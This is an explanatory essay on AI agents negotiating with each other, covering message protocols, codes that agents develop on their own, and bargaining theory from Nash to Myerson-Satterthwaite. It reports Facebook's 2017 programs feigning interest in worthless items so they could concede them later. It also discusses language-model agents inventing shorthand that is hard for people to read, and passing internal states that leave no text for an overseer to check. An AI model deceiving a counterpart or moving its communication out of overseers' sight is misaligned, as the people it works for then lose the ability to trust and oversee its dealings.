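That freedom makes messages ambiguous. "We could live with 75" might be an offer or a hint. NLIP's designers expect such problems and rely on the agents to resolve them in conversation. In an example from Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol* (2026), an agent registers with a directory as "idempotent", meaning that repeating a request to it does no harm. The directory's language model records the opposite, but the agent corrects the entry when the model reads it back. This works well when the recipient repeats what it understood and the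 other side has no reason to let a mistake stand, but a rival might not correct an error in its favour.

Free text also makes it harder to tell whether a deal exists. Albayaydh and Zhao had pairs of language-model agents divide two goods, 30 times under each set of rules. When the smaller of their two models negotiated in free text, a program that searched the transcripts for signs of acceptance at first found agreement in 70% of the runs. After they corrected the program, it found agreement in 90% of a new set of runs. They read the three failures and found that two were real agreements. The program had missed one because the agent stated the agreed division without using the word "ACCEPT", and the other because the agent put the word on the same line as the terms. In the third run, an agent had added "ACCEPT" to its own counter-proposal.

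With typed messages, both models reached a recognised agreement every time. Among runs that ended in a deal, the larger model's average joint value rose from 76.1% to 83.5% of the maximum, but the smaller model's rose only from 75.3% to 75.8%. Both were small Llama models, so stronger ones might gain less from the added structure. Acceptances could still be hard to recognise with stronger models, since the difficulty lay partly in the program that read the transcripts.

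Typed offers are also easier to check. In further runs, Albayaydh and Zhao placed a program between the agents to return any message that broke the rules. The results varied less from run to run with both models. Checking free text this way would take another language model, which could misread a message or be manipulated by a prompt injection.

But a checker also enforces any mistakes in the rules. Albayaydh and Zhao's format requires the shares claimed in the two agents' latest proposals to total no more than 100%. Taken literally, this rule would stop the second fleet from claiming 55% of the bays after the first had claimed 60%, although negotiations normally start with conflicting claims.

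A sensible compromise is to let the agents talk freely but make only typed messages binding. They could discuss bays, vehicle washes and Saturdays in prose until one of them put the full terms into a typed offer, which the other would accept by citing its identifier. A2A can already carry both, because one message can have a text part and a data part. The two companies would still need a rule for when the parts conflict. The terms of a typed offer can also be ambiguous, so an acceptance of "half the loading bays" can be valid even if each agent has a different half in mind.

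## Can machines that share no language create one?

People designed KQML, A2A and the other message formats that agents use. Two agents with no common format could in principle build one by trial and error. The philosopher David Lewis explained in his 1969 book *Convention* how signals can acquire meaning without prior agreement. His model became a standard tool in research on emergent communication, the study of codes that machines develop on their own.

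### How a signal gets its meaning

In Lewis's signalling game, a sender sees which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and takes one of two actions. Each state has one right action, and both players gain if the receiver takes it. Suppose a sensor at the depot gate detects whether the loading bay is free or full and can flash a blue or a yellow lamp to a van outside, which can drive in or wait. Two codes work perfectly, blue for free and yellow for full, or the reverse, and neither is better than the other. The players can also get stuck if the lamp always flashes blue and the van ignores it. The van can then only guess whether the bay is free, and the sensor gains nothing by changing its signals.

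The sensor and the van can find one of the working codes through simple reinforcement. In an urn model of this process, the sensor has one urn for "free" and one for "full", each with a blue ball and a yellow ball. The van has an urn for each lamp colour, each with a "drive in" ball and a "wait" ball. In every round, each player draws a ball from the urn that matches what it has seen, does what the ball indicates and puts the ball back. If the van did the right thing, both players add another ball of the kind they drew to the same urn.

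At first the van is right half the time. Suppose the bay is free, the lamp happens to flash blue and the van drives in. The "free" urn now has two blue balls and one yellow, and the van's blue urn has two "drive in" balls and one "wait". The next time the bay is free, the van's chance of getting it right is 61%. If the bay is full, the chance drops to 42%, because a blue flash is now more likely to bring the van in. But when the bay is full, yellow now works half the time and blue only a third of the time, so the "full" urn tends to gain more yellow balls than blue, and both players lean towards using blue for free and yellow for full.

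Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved in 2009 that, with two equally likely states, this process reaches a perfect code with probability one. With more states, it can settle on a code that uses the same signal for two of them.

All this depends on the same outcome rewarding both players. If the depot earned a fee from every van that drove in, even when the bay was full, the sensor would learn to flash whichever colour brought vans in, and the vans would learn to ignore the signal.

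### What talk can convey when interests diverge

Economists call a message cheap talk if it binds nobody and sending it does not reduce the sender's payoff. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information such messages can carry when the sender and receiver want different things.

Suppose the depot has 100 parking spaces and the first fleet's agent allocates them. The second fleet's agent knows how many spaces its vans will need next month, and every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The first agent's goal is to reserve exactly that number, while the second's is to get a margin of 10 more. The first agent therefore can't rely on an exact figure from the second. If it reserved whatever number the second reported, the second would add 10 to its true need, and if it subtracted 10 to correct for this, the second would add 20.

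A vaguer message can still work, such as "few" for fewer than 30 spaces and "many" for 30 or more. The first agent reserves 15 spaces after "few" and 65 after "many", the middle of each range. If the second fleet needs 20, its agent would like 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it has no reason to claim "many". The cutoff is 30 because an agent whose fleet needs exactly 30 would like 40, which is 25 away from both 15 and 65.

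In this example, a margin of 1 allows at most seven distinct messages, a margin of 5 at most three, and a margin of 10 at most two. At margins of 25 or more, no message carries any information, and the first agent does best to reserve 50 whatever message it receives. Even with a small margin, the messages may convey nothing, because a sender that expects to be ignored has no reason to make them informative.

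The members of a team have a margin of zero, so they can believe each other's reports. Bargainers often lack even the partial common interest of the parking example, in which both agents want the reservation to rise with the need. When the fleets haggle over the joint bill of 140, the second fleet gains if the first believes that the second can afford less, whatever its real limit. The first fleet therefore learns nothing when the second merely states its limit. Talk is still useful where the fleets' interests align, for instance about which hours each needs the bays, if their busy times differ.

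### Early experiments with bargaining programs

Before large language models, researchers tested whether machines could create a shared language by using small neural networks that learned from reward. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of agents to divide peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent valued the items differently and could not see the other's values. The agents took turns for between four and ten moves, and got nothing if they reached no deal.

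Cao and colleagues gave their agents two channels. On the proposal channel, an agent sent the division of items it wanted, and if the other agent accepted it, it bound them both. On the linguistic channel, an agent sent strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start and were not binding. When only the linguistic channel was open, the agents still made proposals but couldn't see each other's. The researchers rewarded self-interested agents for their own items and "prosocial" agents for the total value the pair obtained.

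Self-interested agents that could exchange only symbols achieved 75% of the best possible joint value, slightly less than the 77% they achieved with no communication. They reached 87% with both channels open. Prosocial agents reached 99% with symbols alone, compared with 95% without communication.

The messages show why, since the self-interested agents mostly repeated a single symbol. The researchers trained a separate program to work out the second agent's hidden values from the messages. It was right 81% of the time for prosocial pairs but only 25% for self-interested ones, barely above the 20% baseline. Even in the prosocial pairs, almost all the information went from the second agent, which signalled its values, to the first, which used them to find a good division.

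Cao and colleagues suggest that language needs cooperation to emerge, but testing one kind of learner in one game is not enough to establish that. Each game was also a one-off, and they suspect that self-interested agents might use the symbols more honestly if they met repeatedly and could punish a lie. However, Lazaridou and Baroni's survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) lists a similar failure of cheap talk in another set of games with partly conflicting interests. The self-interested agents in Cao and colleagues' study did learn to bargain through proposals, because the other side could hold them to whatever they proposed.

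A year earlier, researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech had started from English instead. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Mike Lewis (not the philosopher), Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 dialogues in which paid workers divided books, hats and balls. A neural network first learned to imitate the workers, then practised against another copy of itself to win more points. When both copies kept learning, their messages drifted away from English. The researchers therefore stopped one copy from learning and added a round of training on the human dialogues after every four rounds of practice.

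The language drifted because the programs were rewarded for points, not grammar. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the message "i i can i i i everything else", meaning roughly "I'll have three, and you have everything else". The programs were rivals, but they had a reason to make their offers understood, because each recorded the deal separately after the talks and both scored zero if the records conflicted. They had no such reason to be honest about how much they valued each item, and some feigned interest in a worthless item so that they could concede it later.

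That summer, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down its robots after they invented a language. According to Kahn, the researchers wanted programs that could negotiate with people, so they just adjusted the experiment and continued the work. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) reports that Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and objected that it confused changing an experiment's parameters with shutting it down.

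Both experiments used small networks that could play only one game, whereas today's language-model agents can already use English and many data formats. These agents usually share a language, but they may have reasons to replace it with something shorter.

### Writing a protocol in words and running it as code

One such reason is cost, since a company pays for every message that a large model reads or writes. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) proposes Agora, a system in which agents work out their own formats for recurring requests. In the paper's example, a tour company's agent asks a weather service's agent for forecasts. At first both use English. After several requests, they negotiate a format in which the tour agent sends a place and a date, and the weather agent returns the temperature, the rainfall and one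 of four words describing the weather.

The agents record the format in a protocol document, a plain-text description with everything another agent needs to follow it. A hash, a short string computed from the text, identifies the document. Each agent then writes a small program to handle its side. Later requests include the hash, and the programs handle them without the language model. If a program fails, the agents go back to English. Other agents can download the document and use the same format.

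Negotiating the format and writing the programs cost 4.3 cents, while one exchange in English cost 2.0 cents on average, so the format saved money by the third use. In a larger demonstration, 100 agents handled 1,000 requests, such as booking hotels and ordering food. This cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 in English. Model prices have changed since 2024, and the researchers connected the agents by hand.

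Agora saves money only when requests recur. The fleets might invent a format for swapping bays every morning, but they have little reason to invent one for a depot lease they negotiate perhaps once a year. They could also use a protocol document to define the offers, acceptances and expiry times that A2A lacks. The document's hash would prove that both fleets had the same text, but their programs could still interpret an ambiguous word differently. Agents using Agora do create a code, but they need a shared language to do it, and people can still read the result.

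### GibberLink's ready-made code

In early 2025, a video of two voice agents on a phone call spread widely. The agents began in English, established that both were machines, and switched to electronic chirps. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites the demonstration as a sign that agents "have begun to leave the human codebook".

The agents invented nothing themselves, since their chirps came from ggwave, an existing program that encodes data as sound and that anybody could use to decode it. Anton Pidkuiko and Boris Starkov built GibberLink at a London hackathon run by ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic voices. According to *Gibberlink*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, they gave each agent a software tool and told it to use the tool once it realised that the other party was an AI and had agreed to switch. In an example from ElevenLabs, the data is a short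 record with the number of guests and the check-in date.

ElevenLabs' *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?* quotes an employee's claim that the method is "80% more efficient". Any efficiency gain comes from skipping synthetic speech, so two agents that exchange text would not get it.

### Shorthand between language models

Language-model agents can also develop a code without further training, because they can read earlier exchanges. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Structure*, had two copies of GPT-5.4 mini play a signalling game with eight objects for 200 rounds. In each round both agents saw four of the objects, and the sender indicated one of them with a string of arbitrary letters. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The most reliable pairs, which had 25 possible messages and a private notebook for each agent, reached 86.7%.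 Without notebooks, agents did worse when there were many possible messages, since they could see only the last 20 rounds. Eight objects is a small vocabulary, and the prompt had told the agents to develop consistent conventions.

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task. One agent observes a sick alien, and another has the treatment manual. Each character they send uses up one second of the time they have to save the alien. The researchers ran the task 120 times with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, allowing either 2,000 characters or 150. In half the runs, the agents could discuss their performance between rounds without penalty.

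The agents kept to English when they had 2,000 characters, but often developed codes when they had only 150 and could confer. In one run, "@L12gA" meant to sound a gentle tone near all six of the alien's faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left. Agents that couldn't confer generally failed, and even those that could failed more often than not. The weaker open models in the study, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, developed no codes. But Llama could partly learn a code by watching others use it, and newcomers running on the stronger models learned faster the more rounds they had seen. Some newcomers asked what a symbol meant.

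Stengel-Eskin and colleagues call the codes incomprehensible to humans, but they infer this from how the messages look and from perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model trained on English. Average perplexity rose from about 320 under the easiest conditions to 1,700 under a tight limit with discussions, but ordinary abbreviations also raise perplexity. One message for the same treatment reads "T1 lf gnt 12s", and somebody who knew the task could probably guess "left", "gentle" and "12 seconds". The agents also agreed on their conventions in the discussions between rounds, so a person who could read those discussions would know what much of the code means.

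Other recent experiments give mixed results. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, found that pairs of people develop shared descriptions, as do pairs of models, but mixed pairs do not. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports that agents succeeded in describing abstract shapes to each other without forming conventions particular to the pair. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026), agents developed more concise language, and codes that outsiders found hard to interpret, when the researchers explicitly prompted them to.

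The difference may arise because people tire of repeating a long description, while a model has no such pressure unless somebody sets a limit or asks for brevity. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), added that pressure in training by rewarding both success and short messages. Jones and colleagues note that the resulting conventions worked with human listeners, so a shorter code can still be understandable to people.

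Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, proposing a compressed dialect to replace English and answering each other in it. This is a single case, and people may have prompted the posts. Kahn reports that of three widely shared screenshots of Moltbook agents discussing private channels, two were linked to people marketing messaging apps and the third showed a post that didn't exist. He also argues that such agents can't learn a private language the way Facebook's programs did, because their models no longer change. His argument may hold for Moltbook, but *GlossoGen* has since shown that agents can build a code from the messages they can see even when their models stay fixed.

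*Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) found that one model could compress text into a form that people struggle to read but other models could interpret without extra training. An overseer could therefore have a separate model translate it. Translation is harder when agents exchange no text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* points to systems that pass a model's stored internal calculations directly to another agent, which is faster but leaves no text for an observer to read. This method suits agents that one company controls, but the two fleets would need compatible models and access to each other's internal data, which A2A is designed to keep hidden.

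## What agreement should two rational agents reach?

The fleets' agents can now find each other and exchange offers that both understand, but they still have to divide a saving of 40 a day. Suppose each knows exactly what every deal is worth to the other, which competitors seldom do. Even then, economists long doubted that rationality alone could determine the split. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, recall that most attributed the outcome to a vague "bargaining ability" until the mathematician John Nash derived a definite answer in 1950.

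### The largest product of gains

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, listed conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet and proved that only one agreement meets them all. His model leaves out the offers and counter-offers. He measured gains in utility, a number for how much a side values an outcome. Utility also accounts for risk, so a side values an outcome with a utility of 10 exactly as much as a coin toss between outcomes with utilities of 0 and 20.

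Textbooks list four conditions, or axioms. Efficiency rules out wasteful deals, such as the one in which each fleet kept a spare van. Symmetry means that the agents gain equally if their positions are identical. Scale invariance means that the units in which each agent measures its utility don't affect the deal. (Nash built this into his definition of utility instead of listing it as an axiom.) Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that if the agents would pick a certain deal from a list, they must still pick it when other options are removed.

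The only rule that satisfies all four is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point, called the Nash bargaining solution. If the first fleet gains 10 of the 40 and the second gains 30, the product is 300. Gains of 15 and 25 give 375, and the product is largest, at 400, when each fleet gains 20. The first fleet then pays 80 of the joint bill and the second pays 60.

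Now suppose the fleets can't pay each other and have to choose between three plans for the depot.

| Plan | First fleet's gain | Second fleet's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 40 | 300 |
| B | 12 | 26 | 38 | 312 |
| C | 22 | 21 | 43 | 462 |

Plan C has the largest product. It also has the largest sum, but the sum is a poor guide because it depends on the units. If the second company counted its gains in a currency worth a third as much, its figures would triple, and plan B would have the largest sum, 90 to C's 85. All three products would triple too, so C would still have the largest. Nash also lets the agents choose between plans at random, but a coin toss between A and B would give them 21 and 18 on average, and C gives each of them more.

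Plan C also shows how Nash's proof works. We first change each side's units so that C is worth 1 to both. In these units, no plan or lottery has gains that add up to more than 2, because if one did, the agents could mix a little of it with C and get a product larger than C's. We then extend the list to include every pair of gains that adds up to 2 or less. The two sides' positions on that list are identical, so efficiency and symmetry require a gain of 1 each, which is plan C. Finally, we cross off everything the fleets can't do. Plan C is still on the list, so by the fourth axiom they must still choose it.

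The even split of the 40 depends on both companies valuing money in proportion to its amount. Suppose the second company is short of cash and cares most about the first few units it saves, so that its utility is the square root of its gain. The product is then largest when the first company gains 26.7 and the second 13.3, so the company that needs the deal more gets less from it. Nash's solution is therefore a doubtful standard of fairness, and Binmore and colleagues write that such theories have only "peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement would be.

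### When a better list makes one side worse off

The fourth axiom is the most disputed. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaced it with monotonicity. Under this condition, if the second side can now get more than before for every gain the first side might demand, the second side's share of the agreement should not fall.

Nash's solution can break this condition. Suppose the fleets can choose a plan that gives them 30 each, a plan that gives the first 40 and the second nothing, or the reverse, and can draw lots between plans. Nash's solution is 30 each, with a product of 900. Then a new plan becomes available, worth 40 to the first fleet and 28 to the second. This improves the second fleet's prospects. If the first fleet insists on 30, for example, the second can now get 31 through a lottery instead of 30. But the new plan has a product of 1,120,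 so Nash's solution switches to it and the second fleet drops from 30 to 28.

Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, each side gets the same fraction of the most it could get. Each fleet could get at most 40, both before and after the new plan. The solution gives each fleet 30 before and 30.8 after, so both benefit.

With plans A, B and C, the first fleet can gain at most 30 and the second at most 26. Plan C gives the first fleet 73% of its maximum and the second 81%. To equalise these percentages, the agents would draw lots, with an 11% chance of plan A and an 89% chance of plan C, for average gains of 22.9 and 19.8. If plan A became impossible, the first fleet's maximum would fall to 22, and the solution would shift to gains of 19.0 and 22.5. Nash's solution would be plan C in both cases.

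Nash's solution can give a side less when its options improve. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives an agent a reason to pad the list with plans that favour its own side, because they raise its claim even if the other side would never agree to them. Rationality alone doesn't determine which solution to use, so two well-informed agents could fail to agree because their programmers had picked different axioms. This disagreement wouldn't arise over the original 40, since both solutions divide it equally.

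### Taking turns

Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, described a second way to find the solution: model the talks as a game and work out how rational players would play it. The economist Ariel Rubinstein did this in 1982 for agents who take turns making offers. They make one offer per round and have no deadline, but a deal loses value with each round of delay. The first fleet's patience, d1, is the fraction of a deal's value that is left if the fleet gets the deal one round later, and d2 is the second fleet's patience.

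Let x be the share of the surplus that the first fleet gets when it proposes, and y the share that the second gets when it proposes. A proposer needs to offer only as much as the other side could get by refusing and waiting for its own turn. If the second fleet refuses, it gets y a round later, which is worth d2 × y now. So x = 1 − d2 × y, and by the same reasoning y = 1 − d1 × x. Putting the second equation into the first gives

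x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2).

If the first fleet's patience is 0.9 and the second's is 0.8, x is 0.2 / 0.28, or 71.4%. The first fleet gets 28.6 of the 40 if it proposes. If the second fleet proposes, it keeps 14.3 and offers 25.7, which is 0.9 times the 28.6 that the first fleet could get by waiting. In both cases the other agent accepts at once.

The second fleet's agent might threaten to refuse anything under 20. But if the first fleet offers 11.4, the second would gain nothing by refusing, because it would get only 14.3 a round later, which is worth 11.4 now. Rubinstein considered only strategies in which an agent would never be worse off for carrying out a threat when the time came. Game theorists call such a set of strategies a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

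The two equations assume an agent makes the same demand every time it proposes. Binmore and colleagues reproduce a short proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton that no other equilibrium exists. Let m be the smallest share the first fleet can get as proposer in any equilibrium. When the second fleet proposes, it can't keep more than 1 − d1 × m, because the first could refuse and get at least m in the next round. The second fleet will therefore accept any offer above d2 × (1 − d1 × m), which leaves the first at least 1 − d2 × (1 − d1 × m). So m is at least that amount, and solving for m shows that it is at least x. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that the largest possible share is at most x.

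The proposer's advantage shrinks as the rounds get shorter. If both sides have a patience of 0.9, the proposer gets 21.1 of the 40. If shorter rounds raise it to 0.99, the proposer gets 20.1. As the length of a round approaches zero, each side's gain approaches 20, as in Nash's solution. With the unequal patience of the example, the first fleet's gain approaches 27.2, whichever side proposes first. This division maximises a weighted version of Nash's product, in which the more patient side's gain counts for more.

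The risk of a breakdown can replace impatience as the reason to agree. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) studies agents whose talks might collapse after any refusal. As that risk becomes very small, the outcome again approaches Nash's solution. If the agents don't mind waiting and both face the same risk, the Nash product is unweighted.

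Small changes to the rules can overturn these results, and some of those changes are likely in software. Suppose each side pays a fixed fee per round, such as the price of running a language model for one more message. If the first company pays 0.01 a round and the second pays 0.02, the first gets the whole 40 when it proposes and 39.99 when it responds. If their fees are equal, many outcomes are possible, including some in which the agents waste several rounds before agreeing.

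The smallest unit of money matters too. Binmore and colleagues point out in their 1989 survey that if two players can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and both have a patience above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. They expect this to matter rarely in practice. But it could be normal between programs, because an agent that gets an answer within a second loses almost nothing by waiting another round.

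### What counts as no deal

Suppose a third company offers the first fleet a different arrangement that would save it 10 a day. In the alternating-offers model with equal patience and short rounds, this offer doesn't change the split. The first fleet can expect 20 from the talks, so it won't walk away for 10, and the second fleet's agent knows this. If the rival offer were worth 24, the second fleet would have to match it and would keep only 16. Treating the original offer of 10 as the first fleet's disagreement point would instead leave 30 to divide, and the first fleet would get 25.

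A change in what a fleet earns *during* the talks has a different effect. If the first fleet's own running costs fell from 100 to 90, the surplus would shrink to 30. Each fleet would gain 15, so the first would pay 75 of the joint bill instead of 80.

The result for rival offers also depends on when an agent may leave. It holds if an agent can leave only after refusing the other side's offer. Shaked found that if an agent can also leave as soon as the other side refuses its offer, as a caller can by hanging up, there are several equilibria. In some, the other side believes a "final offer" and gives in. Whoever writes the protocol can therefore shift the outcome by deciding when an agent may leave.

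The sides may also try to change the disagreement point. Suppose the second company threatens to undercut the first's prices if the talks fail, which would cost the first fleet 15 a day and the second 5. If the threat is binding, the disagreement point moves from zero gains to losses of 15 and 5. Measured from that point, the agents have 60 to divide and each gets 30, which leaves the first fleet with a gain of 15 and the second with 25. The threat has earned the second company 5 a day without being carried out. In 1953 Nash extended his theory to cover such threats, assuming both sides can bind themselves to carry them out. Without such a commitment, the first fleet's agent can ignore the threat, since acting on it would cost the second company 5 a day.

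Patient agents may even delay a deal that both want. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, what each side earns before a deal depends on how both behave during that time. The model can have many equilibria, some with long delays, even though both sides are fully rational and know everything about each other. Competing delivery companies are often in this position, because they keep setting prices against each other while their agents negotiate.

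### Who should concede?

Rubinstein's agents settle on the first offer, without haggling. A programmer might also want a rule for agents whose opening demands conflict. In the monotonic concession protocol, both agents make a proposal each round. An agent can repeat its last proposal or improve it for the other side, but it can't take back a concession. If neither concedes, the talks end without a deal. Endriss (2006), in *Bilateral Negotiation*, credits Rosenschein and Zlotkin with naming both this protocol and the Zeuthen strategy that goes with it. The strategy follows a principle that the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen published in 1930.

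Suppose the first fleet demands 32 of the 40, leaving 8 for the second, and the second demands 28, leaving 12 for the first. Each agent calculates a risk value, the largest risk of breakdown it could accept by holding out. The first fleet would lose 20 by giving in, since it would get 12 instead of 32, and would lose all 32 in a breakdown, so its risk value is 20/32, or 0.625. The second fleet would lose 20 by giving in and 28 in a breakdown, so its risk value is 20/28, or 0.714. Under Zeuthen's rule, the side with the lower risk value concedes because it has less reason to gamble, so the first fleet concedes here.

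The first fleet concedes just enough to make the second fleet's risk value the lower one. In whole numbers, it cuts its demand to 27, which changes the risk values to 0.556 for the first fleet and 0.536 for the second. The second fleet then cuts its demand to 26, the first to 25, and so on until each demands 20.

They arrive at Nash's solution because the side whose proposal has the smaller product always has the lower risk value, and it concedes until its proposal has the larger product. The first fleet's opening proposal has a product of 32 × 8 = 256 and the second's has 12 × 28 = 336, so the first fleet concedes first. The products rise with each concession until they reach 400.

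Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, obtains an equal split from a similar intuition, that the side with the larger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough. But when the risk values are equal, Zeuthen's rule requires both agents to concede, and an agent that expects the other to follow the rule can do better by standing still. If both reason this way, neither concedes and the talks fail. Each agent also needs the other's true values to calculate the other's risk, so the rule gives both a motive to lie.

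### Sharing one agent between two principals

Some deals last for years, and the parties don't know what will happen in that time. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, study a single agent that acts for two principals, such as a dispatch system owned by both fleets. An older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi suggests that such an agent should give each principal's utility a fixed weight and maximise the total. Critch and Russell prove that this can be inefficient if the principals have different beliefs.

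In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour. A robot that gives fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's preferences can't match it, because the colour doesn't change what the cake is worth to either of them.

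Critch and Russell show that an efficient agent has to adjust the weights as it learns. It multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal had given to what the agent has since observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake turns out to be red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, cutting it in half scores 10, and giving it all to Bob scores 1.5, so the agent gives it all to Alice. If each had been only 60% sure, the weights would be 0.3 and 0.2, and the agent would cut the cake in half, because that would score 10 and giving it all to Alice would score 9.

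Mild disagreements can have a large effect over time. Suppose the fleets' dispatch system makes ten observations, and the first company had given each one a probability of 60% while the second had given each 40%. If the companies' weights began equal, they would now be about 58 to 1, and the system would be working almost entirely for the first company.

Both companies might agree to this at the start, but it is efficient only by their own forecasts, which can't both be right. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet. Whatever the colour of the cake, one gets 30 and the other nothing, whereas cutting it in half would have given them 40 in total. The loser then has a strong reason to back out, and Critch and Russell acknowledge that the principals must still be willing to uphold the contract after it has settled their bets.

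They also assume that each principal knows what the other believes and still disagrees. In practice, Alice might take Bob's confidence as a sign that he knows something about the cake, and become less sure herself. Their theorem does not determine the starting weights, so the fleets would still have to bargain over those, perhaps by Nash's rule.

### Why three parties may never settle

When two agents bargain, neither can do better than the disagreement point without the other, but among three agents, two can make a deal and leave out the third.

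Suppose a third delivery company joins the talks. The depot has room for two fleets, and any two of them can save 40 a day by sharing it. The first and second agree to take 20 each. The third then offers the second 25 and keeps 15 for itself, which makes both better off. The first now has nothing, so it offers the third 20 and keeps 20. The second is now left out and can outbid the first in turn.

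No division stops this. In a stable deal, each pair would get at least the 40 it could secure alone, so the shares of the three pairs would add up to at least 120. That sum counts each company twice, so the three companies would need at least 60 in total, but they have only 40 to share. Economists say that such a game has an empty core, where the core is the set of divisions that no group can improve on by breaking away.

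A three-way agreement can still be stable if the third party contributes enough. If all three fleets saved 40 but any pair could save only 24, an equal division would give each pair 26.7, and no pair would gain by leaving.

Even if all three must agree, so that no pair can break away, Rubinstein's method no longer gives a single answer. Binmore and colleagues describe an example by Shaked in which three players take turns to propose a division, and both of the others have to accept it. If their patience is at least 0.5, every division is an equilibrium. If one player demands more than its expected share, all three then expect another player, one offered less than half, to receive everything in the next round. That player refuses the offer, because the whole amount a round later is worth at least half of it now. Since all three foresee this refusal, nobody departs from the expected division.

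The players reach a single answer if their strategies ignore what happened earlier in the talks. With a patience of 0.9, they would then divide 40 into 14.8, 13.3 and 12.0, in the order they propose. A protocol could also stop the fleets from outbidding each other by making the first signed deal final. But that rewards whichever pair signs first, and somebody outside the talks has to enforce it.

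### Agents that can't reason without limit

Finding the largest of three products is easy, but a real depot contract might have 20 optional clauses, which can be combined in more than a million ways. The agents would need to know what each combination is worth to both companies, and few companies could tell their agent even what each one is worth to the company itself.

Researchers who build negotiating programs therefore rely largely on rules of thumb and learned strategies. Mohammad's *Tackling the Protocol Problem in Automated Negotiation* identifies two main lines of recent work, one on better strategies for alternating offers and the other on mechanisms that need a trusted third party. Researchers in both almost always test their designs on a chosen set of negotiations, and a strategy that does well on that set may do badly elsewhere. Experiments are also needed to find out how close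 language-model agents come to the theoretical results.

Rubinstein's argument also requires each agent to believe that the other reasons as well as it does. Suppose the second fleet uses a simple program that refuses anything under 20, and the first fleet's agent can see this. The program can't reconsider, so its refusal is not an empty threat. The agent does best to offer 20, although the theory gives the second fleet only 11.4. A crude program can thus get more than a perfectly rational one. But if both companies install such programs and each demands 24, they will never agree, and both will lose the saving.

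## What changes when each side hides what it wants?

Nobody can find Nash's solution, the deal with the largest product of gains, without knowing what the deal is worth to both sides. Competing companies rarely share this information. Suppose each fleet knows its own daily cost, 100 for the first and 80 for the second, but not the other's. Both know the joint bill would be 140. The first would pay up to 100 of it. The second would pay up to 80, so it needs the first to pay at least 60. The talks therefore resemble a sale in which the buyer values the goods at 100, the seller values them at 60, and neither knows the other's figure.

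If the first fleet's agent admits it would pay 100, the second can hold out for 99. Each agent therefore has a reason to understate what the deal is worth to its side. If both understate it too much, they lose a deal that would have saved 40.

### Why some worthwhile deals must fail

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that better rules can't fully solve this. In their model, one seller has a single object that one buyer wants. Each knows its own value for the object and treats the other's as a random draw, independent of its own, from a known range. Every value in each range is possible, and the two ranges overlap. Both sides are risk-neutral.

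The theorem is that no mechanism can meet three requirements at once when both sides pursue their own interests. First, the mechanism must be voluntary, so that no trader expects to lose by taking part, whatever value that trader places on the object. Second, the budget must balance, so that the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. Third, the object must change hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

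This covers every possible protocol because of the revelation principle. A coordinator can replace any protocol by asking each side for its value in confidence and then playing that side's equilibrium strategy for it. If a side could gain by lying to the coordinator, it could also have gained by playing differently in the original protocol, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. It is therefore enough to study mechanisms in which honesty is each side's best choice if the other is honest.

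A mechanism must reward agents for reporting their values honestly, and we can calculate the reward when the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose every worthwhile trade takes place. A buyer with a value of 0.60 then gets the object 60% of the time, whenever the seller's value is below 0.60. A buyer with a value of 0.61 could claim 0.60 and trade on the same terms, but the object is worth 0.01 more to it. Because it would get the object 60% of the time, it would expect to gain 0.006 more than the buyer at 0.60. The mechanism must therefore let it expect at least that much more for reporting its true value.

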